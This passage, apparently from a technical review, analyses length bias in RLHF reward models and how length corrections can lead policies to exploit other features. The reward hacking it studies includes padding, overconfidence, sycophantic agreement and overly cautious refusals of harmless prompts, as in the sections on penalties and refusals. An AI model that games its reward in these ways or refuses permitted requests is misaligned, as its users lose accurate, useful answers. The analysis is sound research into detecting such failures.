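Commercial interfaces offer a simpler version. openai-client-base's *Verbosity*, a documentation page for software that connects to OpenAI's models, lists the values low, medium and high. Another client's page, *verbosity method*, describes low as terse, medium as the default and high as suitable for audits or teaching when using GPT-5 models. *Verbosity* from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, lists five levels, from low to max.

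None of these levels specifies a word count, so it is hard to tell when a model has failed to follow one. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a user complains that the low setting has no effect when reasoning is off. The thread also contains what looks like a hidden prompt line giving the desired verbosity on a scale from 1 to 10. If it is genuine, the setting is a length instruction, and it works only as well as the model has learned to follow such instructions.

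Reward models need to follow these requests too. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests whether they can adapt to a user's stated preferences, using verbose and concise versions of the same text. Its rewriting prompt requires both versions to keep all the original ideas but calls for extra examples and background in the verbose one, so the two differ in content as well as length.

### Limits without useful answers

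A response can satisfy a length limit and still be useless. In an example from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, a user asks for help with handwriting in 20 words or less. The LIFT-DPO policy replies, "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" This reply gives no advice. With a 40-word limit, the same policy does recommend regular practice, better posture and guidelines.

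A minimum length encourages padding instead. When the prompt set a minimum, a LIFT-plus policy built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 664 words and won 10% of comparisons against its starting model, while Rc-DPO averaged 430 words and won 46%.

A maximum length caps how much a policy can gain from padding but doesn't remove the incentive to pad up to the limit. The judge in the LIFT benchmark isn't given the limit, so any preference it has for longer answers still applies up to that point. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LIFT-DPO's answers averaged 161 words, compared with 143 for ordinary DPO, even though they exceeded their limits less often.

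### Prompts that give no length

Most prompts don't specify a length, so the model needs a default. Only 3 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions include an explicit length constraint, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* found that such constraints are also rare in public preference datasets.

LIFT-DPO learns its default length from the original preference pairs, which carry whatever length bias the raters had. Without a stated limit, its Llama-3-8B-Instruct policy still averaged 285 words, compared with 308 for ordinary DPO. A developer can also state a default in the system prompt, which precedes every conversation. Claude 3's system prompt told it to give concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex or open-ended ones. The model still has to classify each question, and its preference training affects that classification too.

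## Why a correction can pass its test and fail in use

Developers usually test a length correction on a fixed set of prompts and responses, such as a benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues call this set the audit distribution. A policy optimized against the corrected reward generates its own responses, which form the policy-induced distribution. The two distributions can differ a lot, because optimization moves the policy toward responses that the corrected reward scores highly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) raises the same problem for accuracy. During RLHF, a reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other responses may be misleading.

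A test can also mislead in a simpler way, by measuring comparisons that optimization never uses. A pooled correlation between reward and length does this.

### How a pooled correction can create a bias

Suppose a reward model gives both answers to a factual prompt a score of 2 and both answers to an essay prompt a score of 4.

| Prompt | Tokens | Score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
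| Factual | 50 | 2 | 1.74 |
| Factual | 100 | 2 | 1.49 |
| Essay | 400 | 4 | 1.96 |
| Essay | 500 | 4 | 1.45 |

The reward model has no length bias on either prompt, since the two answers always tie. But the pooled correlation is 0.98, because the essay answers are longer and score higher. The pooled slope is

$$\frac{\sum(\ell-\bar\ell)(r-\bar r)}{\sum(\ell-\bar\ell)^2} = \frac{750}{146{,}875} \approx 0.0051 \text{ per token}$$

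Subtracting 0.0051 per token brings the pooled correlation to zero. It also makes the shorter answer win on both prompts, by 0.26 and 0.51. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the shorter answer by about 13 on the factual prompt and 165 on the essay prompt.

The slope comes entirely from the gap in scores between the two prompts, which preference data don't determine. The reward model would fit the data equally well if both essay answers scored 2 or if both scored 0. If both scored 2, the slope would be zero and the correction would do nothing. If both scored 0, the slope would be −0.0051 and the correction would make the longer answer win. All three versions of the reward model would train the same policy before correction but three different policies after it.

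Lamparth and colleagues avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before estimating the slope. In the example, this makes every score zero, so the slope is zero and the correction preserves the ties, as it should. If the pooled slope is large but the within-prompt slope is small, most of the association probably comes from differences between prompts.

The pooled correlation does matter for some uses of a reward model. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't affect best-of-N, but can change which responses a developer keeps when selecting the highest-scoring ones across many prompts. Of the four answers above, the top two would be both essays before correction and one answer to each prompt afterward. A developer filtering training data might therefore want a pooled correction, while one training a policy or using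 best-of-N needs a within-prompt correction.

### Best-of-64 with two published corrections

The same thing happens with real reward models. Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated regression calibration, which subtracts the average score at each length, and activation projection, which removes a length direction from the reward model's hidden state. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to generate 64 responses to each AlpacaEval instruction and to each of 1,319 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They fitted the corrections on 293 instructions and 512 problems, then tested them on the other 512 instructions and 807 problems. For each test prompt, they selected the response the reward model scored highest, with and without each correction.

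On AlpacaEval, the calibration cut the average pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 but raised the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rates against the responses that the uncorrected reward model picked. The win rates come from Fein and colleagues, who report the same experiment to an extra decimal place.

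| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, projection | LC win rate, calibration | LC win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.43% | 54.42% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.65% | 46.23% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.07% | 51.48% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.24% | 51.69% |
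| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.19% | 51.76% |
| Average (size only, for correlations) | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 | 49.71% | 51.12% |

Calibration turned a preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models, and it strengthened AllenAI-Llama-8B's preference for shorter answers. Projection moved all five within-prompt correlations between length and reward toward zero, but it also produced the lowest win rate in the table, for AllenAI-Llama-8B. A smaller correlation therefore doesn't guarantee better selections either.

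On the math problems, calibration had the opposite effect and left all five reward models with a preference for longer answers.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, projection | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, calibration | Accuracy, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
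| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| Average (size only, for correlations) | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 | 62.06% | 61.20% | 62.76% |

A likely reason is that harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the calibration curve falls with length. Subtracting the curve then favors long solutions, as in the toy example when the essay answers score 0.

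The effects on the selected answers are small. Projection's higher average accuracy comes entirely from DeBERTa, and the average over the other four reward models is unchanged. Most of calibration's loss comes from AllenAI-Llama-8B, which drops 3.6 points, or about 29 of the 807 problems. Every other change from calibration is five problems or fewer.

The win rates may also be noisier than they look. The paper counts 50.43% as significantly above 50%, which implies a standard error of about 0.2 points. Plain wins and losses on 512 prompts would give a standard error of about 2.2 points, so only DeBERTa's 54.4% would be significantly above 50%. The true standard error could be lower than 2.2 points, since the corrected and uncorrected reward models may often have picked the same response.

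The comparison somewhat favors projection. The two papers share several authors, who proposed projection and built its length direction from long and short responses to the same prompt. They kept calibration at full strength for every reward model, which matches the original default, but a weaker setting might have worked better. If the correlation changes roughly in proportion to the strength, it would have reached zero on AlpacaEval at about a third of full strength for Skywork-Qwen-8B and about two thirds for Skywork-Llama-8B. Calibration would not have helped AllenAI-Llama-8B on AlpacaEval at any strength, because the correlation was already negative and calibration lowered it further.

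Even the within-prompt correlation is an imperfect guide to best-of-N, because it covers all 64 candidates and best-of-N selects only the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that the expected quality of the selected response is a weighted average of quality across the score distribution, with more weight on the top as N grows. At N = 64, the selected response comes from the top 5% 96% of the time. A reward model could therefore be unbiased on average but still favor padding among its highest-scoring responses. Gui and colleagues found few such failures in real sets of candidates, however, and all of them were in code generation.

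### How removing length changes other features

Fixing the within-prompt correlation still leaves the question of what else the policy will do differently. Lamparth and colleagues study this in a model simple enough to solve exactly. It describes each response by three numbers, which we can think of as length $\phi_1$, expressed confidence $\phi_2$ and quality $\phi_3$. Under the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ (the starting model), these follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, standard deviations of 1 and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The learned reward is

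$$r = a\,\phi_1 + b\,\phi_2 + w\,\phi_3 = c^{\top}\phi, \qquad c = (a, b, w)$$

and the true reward depends only on quality. Putting the Gaussian density into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(\phi) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,c^{\top}\phi\Big)$$

Completing the square shows that this is another Gaussian with the same covariance and a mean of $\Sigma c/\beta$. Optimization therefore raises the mean of each feature by that feature's covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$.

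Removing length from the reward changes $c$ from $(a, b, w)$ to $(0, b, w)$. The average of any feature $j$ then changes by

$$\Delta_j = -\,\frac{a\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\phi_1, \phi_j)}{\beta}$$

If $a = 1$, this is simply minus the feature's covariance with length under the reference policy, divided by $\beta$.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the starting model's longer answers tend to sound less confident because they include more caveats, giving length and confidence a covariance of −0.5. Rewarding length encouraged those caveats, so removing that reward raises average confidence by half a standard deviation. This happens even if the reward model neither rewards nor penalizes confidence, because the coefficient $b$ doesn't appear in the formula.

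The same formula applies to quality. If the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, rewarding length also improves quality, and removing that reward lowers it. This may partly explain how Singhal and colleagues improved win rates on some datasets with a reward based only on length.

### Four outcomes of the same correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy optimized against the original reward with the policy optimized against the corrected one. They check whether true quality rose or fell and whether any other irrelevant feature changed. The table shows the results for $a = b = w = \beta = 1$, with confidence and quality uncorrelated with each other. The four cases differ only in the reference policy.

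| Outcome | Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Success with a side effect | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bias substitution | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Here, a correction counts as overcorrection only if quality falls and no other irrelevant feature changes. Bias substitution also includes cases where confidence changes and quality stays the same. If neither quality nor confidence changes, the correction has had no effect that matters for this classification.

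The paper's definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it includes a change in either direction. The paper's example uses a covariance of +0.5 between length and confidence, whereas the table uses −0.5. With +0.5, removing length lowers average confidence from 1.5 to 1, so the policy exploits confidence less, yet the case with lower quality still counts as harmful substitution under the paper's definition. With −0.5, confidence rises from 0.5 to 1, which is what most people would call substitution. The mathematics works with either sign, but a real study should report whether the feature rose or fell.

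### Why no audit score can tell them apart

Suppose a benchmark tests this correction on an audit distribution in which length, confidence and quality are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. Before the correction, the reward's correlation with quality is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, and the reward ranks 69.6% of random pairs correctly. Afterward, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, and the reward ranks 75% of pairs correctly. Its correlation with length falls to zero.

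These results are the same in all four cases, because the reward, the correction and the audit distribution never change. They look like a clear success, but in two of the cases the correction makes the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove their impossibility theorem, that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish the four outcomes, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response. Adding a sycophancy test or more kinds of prompts doesn't help as long as the responses still come from a fixed set.

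The theorem lets the reference policy vary, so it shows only that an audit score can't certify a correction for every policy that someone might train with it. An audit can still be informative about one known policy. If the audit responses come from the reference policy and $\beta$ is known, a developer can weight each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, normalized within each prompt, to estimate what the optimized policy will do.

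This reweighting works only when optimization is light. In the Gaussian example with $\beta = 1$, 10,000 reference responses are about as informative as 1,350 samples from the policy optimized against the corrected reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, they are about as informative as 3 samples, because that policy mostly writes responses that the reference policy almost never produces.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often audit scores mislead in practice. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy and policy performance had a weak positive correlation, and that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to different policies. According to Lamparth and colleagues, that paper's rank correlations reached 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, so accuracy was still a useful guide. *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise found that its scores were a strong signal for best-of-N,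 while a high score was necessary but not sufficient for good results in RLHF.

If the reward isn't linear in length, the correction also depends on which lengths the audit contains, because they affect the estimated slope. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the reward has both a linear and a squared length term. When the audit responses have the same average length as the reference policy's, the estimated slope is 1.00. When they are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, it is −1.40, so subtracting it adds a reward for length. With the reference policy held fixed, the first correction lowers true quality by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.14.

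### Measurements that can tell them apart

A second theorem shows that measuring the two optimized policies is enough to identify the outcome. This is almost true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by changes in those policies, but it makes clear what a developer has to measure. In practice, the developer runs best-of-N or a short training run twice from the same reference policy, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, and compares the quality and other features of the responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating this with at least two reference policies from different model families.

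Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena evaluate a policy's own responses, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them. But they don't report changes in confidence or sycophancy, so their results can't show whether a successful correction had a side effect. The best-of-64 experiment measured no feature except length, so when a correction lowered the win rate, it's unclear whether substitution or overcorrection was the cause.

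Quality needs a measure independent of the reward, such as accuracy on factual questions, because a judge with the same preferences as the reward model would give high scores to the same exploits.

Corrections also change the scale of the reward. In the Gaussian example, the standard deviation of the audit scores falls from 1.73 to 1.41, which weakens optimization as much as raising $\beta$ by 22% would. This change in scale, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure, could explain some of the difference between the two policies. Rescaling the corrected scores to their original spread on the audit set before optimization makes the comparison fairer.

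If quality falls, trying the correction at several partial strengths can show why. If some partial strength gives better quality than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing something useful, as in the overcorrection case above, where quality falls in proportion to the correction's strength.

Finally, the developer has to decide which other features to measure. Lamparth and colleagues suggest at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and also mention formatting and hedging. A policy could still exploit a feature the developer didn't measure, so a test that finds no substitution rules it out only among the measured features.

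## What changes when length is suppressed

Lamparth and colleagues also ran full policy training with and without a length penalty, starting from the same model. Theirs is one of the few published experiments to do this and then measure features that the penalty didn't target.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. GRPO training ran for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, with four responses per prompt, each capped at 256 tokens. The length penalty was $\lambda$ per 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. Each value of $\lambda$ was run with four random seeds, for 12 runs in total.

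The evaluation covered knowledge, confidence and sycophancy. The policies answered each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU with a single letter. They also answered 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA in their own words and stated a probability that each answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared these answers with the reference answers. In the sycophancy test, a user challenged the policy's first answer and the policy answered again.

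The table gives averages over the four seeds, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
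| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| Confidence ranks right above wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |
| All answers changed when challenged | 0.72 | 0.67 (0.63–0.71) | 0.71 (0.67–0.75) | 0.70 (0.66–0.75) |

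Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. The row below it shows the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help tell them apart.

The stronger length penalty shortened responses by 17%. TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by 4 points. Rescaling the stated probabilities couldn't fully correct this, because they also became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The weaker penalty moved accuracy and confidence in the same directions, but these changes weren't clearly significant. RLHF without a penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the changes, not RLHF in general.

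Sycophancy showed no consistent trend. The starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when challenged, which Lamparth and colleagues think left little room for an increase.

### Whether the pressure moved or the answers got worse

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as harmful bias substitution. In their account, once longer answers no longer raised the reward, training led the policy to express more confidence, which reward models also favor.

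Each step of this account has some support. In work by Leng and colleagues, reward models gave the same response a higher score when it came with a higher stated confidence. Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalize hedged correct answers. Language models also sometimes write more when they are unsure, because they add qualifications. Dropping those qualifications would then both save tokens and raise the score.

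Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit showing that this reward model had other weaknesses to exploit. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy rewrote responses without changing their length. They tested 17 attributes, though not confidence, and the reward model favored 10 that a strong language-model judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details.

The GRPO experiment also did not test whether the reward model's reliance on confidence grew. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking by regressing the rewards of many responses to the same prompt on stated confidence, controlling for length. Without that test, a simpler possible explanation is that a strong penalty damaged the policy's free-form answers.

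Calibration worsened as the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. About four fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy, and the rest came from a 0.04 rise in average confidence. A policy with the same fall in accuracy but no change in confidence would show a similar loss of calibration. The previous section's definitions would class that result as overcorrection, so classing this one as substitution depends on the 0.04 rise.

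Even a real rise in confidence wouldn't show that the policy was rewarded for confidence. In the previous section's Gaussian model, removing the reward for length can raise confidence even if confidence has no effect on the reward.

The stronger penalty also pushed responses below their starting length, from an average of 192 tokens before training to 170 after it. The weaker penalty brought the average to 188, close to the starting length, and the evidence of harm there is much weaker. The 256-token cap left the unpenalized runs little room to develop the usual length exploit, and they added only 12 tokens on average. The experiment therefore mostly tests the effect of pushing a policy below its natural length.

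The accuracy estimate is also imprecise. With 1,000 questions, the standard error from chance is only about 1.6 points for a single run, so the interval from 0.29 to 0.52 mostly reflects differences between runs. A standard deviation of about 12 points across the four seeds would produce an interval that wide. Some runs may have lost little accuracy and others a lot.

The figures for the stronger penalty are also slightly inconsistent. The calibration error is 0.41, but as usually calculated it can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the same answers, which is 0.43. One possible cause is that some replies had no readable probability, so they counted as wrong answers but were left out of the calibration figures. That would suggest the policy was getting worse at following the requested format. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure how often the policies declined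 to answer. They consider an increase unlikely, partly because rescaling confidence can't explain the lower accuracy, but that argument doesn't rule out refusals that the grader marked as wrong.

The stable MMLU score suggests that the policy kept its knowledge, but MMLU questions are answered with one letter, so the score reveals little about damage to longer answers. The evaluation also doesn't compare the chat responses, so it can't show whether users would have preferred the shorter ones.

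The experiment is fairly good evidence that a strong length penalty can harm factual answers in a way that a multiple-choice test misses, but weak evidence that the policy began to exploit confidence instead. It covers only one policy, one reward model and one training dataset. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* trained larger policies with the same reward model, and its gentler multiplicative penalty brought length back to about the starting level without lowering win rates, though win rates might not reveal overconfidence.

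### Refusals under a length penalty

Refusals are usually short, so a length penalty raises their reward relative to longer responses. In 2025 experiments summarized by Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues retested the PPO length penalty of Singhal and colleagues on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. The penalized policy's win rate with a GPT-4 judge still declined late in training, and Miao and colleagues identified overly cautious refusals as the remaining exploit.

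The evidence shows that the penalty didn't stop reward hacking, but not that it caused the refusals. For refusals, there are only examples and no comparison of rates between the penalized and unpenalized policies, so the unpenalized policy might have refused just as often.

The survey by Lamparth and colleagues also covers a reward model that Srivastava and colleagues trained on extra examples meant to make it ignore irrelevant features in general, not just length. At every N in best-of-N selection, it chose refusals to harmless prompts slightly more often than the uncorrected reward model did, by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

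The other result is much larger, but it concerns a reward model, not a policy. Wang, Donoway and Murfet changed the weights on preference pairs to reduce a reward model's reliance on style. On the safety prompts in RM-Bench, accuracy fell by 44 points in the split where style favors the better response. They traced the fall to pairs in which a long, helpful answer was better than a short refusal, because their method had reduced the weight on those pairs. The resulting reward model tended to favor refusals of harmless requests. Nobody trained a policy on it, but such a policy could plausibly learn to refuse those requests.

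### Sycophancy and short answers

The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues report that Beigi and colleagues compared responses that exploit a reward model through sycophancy with those that exploit it through length. Both kinds occupied nearly the same region of the model's internal representations, and a detector trained on one also recognized the other. A policy optimized to exploit only one of the two became worse on both.

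If padding and flattery are linked in this way, discouraging padding might also reduce flattery, rather than lead the model to substitute flattery for padding. But these experiments increased the exploits, so they don't show what happens when a correction suppresses one.

Lamparth and colleagues found the opposite association in ordinary model responses. They used a dataset of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept only those in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Eight language models had written 14,375 responses to these posts, and a language-model judge had labeled each by whether it endorsed what the poster did.

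Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). They were shorter on average in six of the eight models. A likely reason is that telling people they were wrong takes more explanation than agreeing with them. A length penalty could therefore favor agreement.

The association between length and sycophancy also depends on how one measures sycophancy. The dataset includes a separate yes-or-no verdict from each model on whether the author was at fault. Wrongly clearing the author had no reliable association with the length of the open-ended response (15 characters shorter, with an interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer). But the verdict comes from a different query, so it doesn't describe the text whose length was measured. The two measures of sycophancy agreed on 72% of responses.

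Training a model to be warmer can also make its answers shorter and more agreeable. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues found that such training increased sycophancy while average length fell from 877 to 734 characters. The warmth training may have caused both changes. None of these studies measured endorsement after suppressing length. The GRPO experiment suppressed length but tested whether the policy gave up factual answers under pressure, which may have little to do with whether it approves of a user's conduct.

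### Formatting, repetition and density of claims

A policy trained to be brief could also use more bullet points, repeat a rewarded phrase or fit more unsupported claims into each sentence. Wang and colleagues give a general reason to expect something like this. When training compresses many human preferences into one score, several easily produced features remain as stand-ins for quality, and optimization favors the easiest. By this reasoning, penalizing one feature should push the policy toward the others, but the size of the shift can't be predicted from this argument.

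Very few studies appear to have measured how length control changes the use of lists, other formatting, repetition or the density of claims in a trained policy's responses. None of the 30 works on reducing reward bias that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports such changes. Cai and colleagues tested their reward model for bias toward formatting, but did not measure the effect on a trained policy. Papers outside the survey may contain such measurements.

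The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained a policy with PPO on three separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. When they gave relevance more weight, the responses became shorter, and the factuality and completeness rewards fell. This suggests that shortening a response can remove accurate content as well as padding. But all three scores came from the reward models used in training, so they aren't an independent measure of quality.

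### Policies that improved without a visible side effect

Several length corrections have produced better policies. ODIN's policies outperformed policies with the same average length that were trained on an ordinary reward. This suggests that removing the reward for length doesn't just create another exploit of equal size. But ODIN's evaluation didn't measure confidence or sycophancy, so it could have missed a smaller side effect.

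Attempts to reproduce ODIN's gain have been less successful. Lamparth and colleagues report that Bu and colleagues trained their own version of ODIN on WebGPT, and that it won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%. Its responses averaged 206 tokens and the ordinary policy's averaged 261, so the judge may have favored the longer responses.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) kept length in the reward. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from examples of good behavior instead of from comparisons. Although the title refers to humans, GPT-5.1 wrote the examples in their main experiments, half for adults and half for children.

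A classifier learns to tell these examples from the policy's own responses. It uses only eight features, namely a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, five topic proportions and length. If $D$ is the classifier's estimated probability that a response is one of the examples, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log D\big(\phi(x,y)\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the eight features. The policy gains reward by producing responses that the classifier mistakes for examples.

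Wiliński and colleagues compared a classifier fitted once, before training, with one refitted during training on the policy's recent responses. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after supervised training on the same examples. The fixed classifier gave positive weight to length. For the adult version, lengthening a response from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the log-odds that it is an example, ignoring interactions between length and the other features.

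The policy learned to exploit the fixed classifier. Its average response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens during training, although the examples averaged 532. By the end, its responses outscored the examples about 92% of the time. With the refitted classifier, length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the classifier barely distinguished the policy's responses from the examples.

Refitting the classifier works because length indicates different things as training proceeds. Once the policy's responses are longer than the examples, extra length suggests that the policy wrote the response, and the new classifier stops treating it as evidence of quality. A fixed length penalty can't adjust in this way. The method still rewards lengths like those of the examples, so its length target is only as good as the examples are.

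The table shows how often each policy beat the original Qwen model, excluding ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair in both orders.

| Starting policy | Length in the reward | Fixed classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| After supervised training | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original model | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original model | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |

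The first row is the clearest counterexample to the idea that stopping a length exploit must lead to another harmful exploit. The supervised policy had a win rate of 79.0% before this training. Training with the fixed reward lowered it by 21 points, while training with the refitted reward raised it by 7. In a direct comparison, the policy trained with the refitted reward won 84.2% of the time.

But leaving length out of the reward worked about as well. Without length, the fixed and refitted classifiers gave nearly the same win rates. For the policy that started from the original model, leaving length out seems to have worked better, by 12 points. The evaluations with and without length ran in separate batches, so small differences between them mean little, but a gap this large is probably real. That policy also never developed the large length exploit that refitting prevented in the other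 policy. Refitting is one way to keep length in a reward safely, but these results don't show that keeping it is worthwhile.

Each result comes from one training seed and one judge, which may favor certain lengths or styles. The experiment also can't rule out substitution. Wiliński and colleagues measured how far the policy's responses were from the examples across all eight features combined. For the supervised policy with the refitted reward, that distance roughly tripled during training, although it started very small. They did not measure confidence, and the helpfulness score came from another language model, which could reward a confident tone.

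### What 30 mitigation papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works that try to remove biases from reward models or preference training. Most of the methods address length. They count a method as a clean success only if there is evidence that the optimized policy's true quality rose and that no other irrelevant feature changed, and none of the 30 works provides that evidence.

Five of the works show a loss of quality in at least one setting. Two of them test balancing preference data by length, one by Singhal and colleagues and the other by Bu and colleagues. A third is the length-regularized DPO of Park and colleagues. The other two, regression calibration and activation projection, lost quality in the best-of-64 experiment in the previous section.

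Twelve others report better policies but lack the side measurements. They include ODIN, the product of experts from Shen and colleagues, FiMi-RM, and the methods of Cai and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. Only three of the twelve track any feature of the policy's responses that could reveal substitution. All three report length, and one also reports refusals. The remaining 13 either don't measure the policy's quality or don't separate the correction's effect on it from that of other changes. None of the 30 measures confidence in the trained policy.

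The survey mostly counts missing measurements, so it doesn't show that substitution is common. More of the works report gains than losses, though authors are more likely to publish methods that worked. Some of the five works with losses also show gains in other settings. None of the five measured other features of the policies, so their losses could come from overcorrection as easily as from substitution.

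The gains reported by the twelve are also less certain than they look, because a single quality measure can miss the damage. In the GRPO experiment, a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen shorter responses with no loss of accuracy. For many of the twelve, checking for such damage may not require new training, since anyone who still has responses from the corrected and uncorrected policies could count their lists, hedges, refusals and factual errors.
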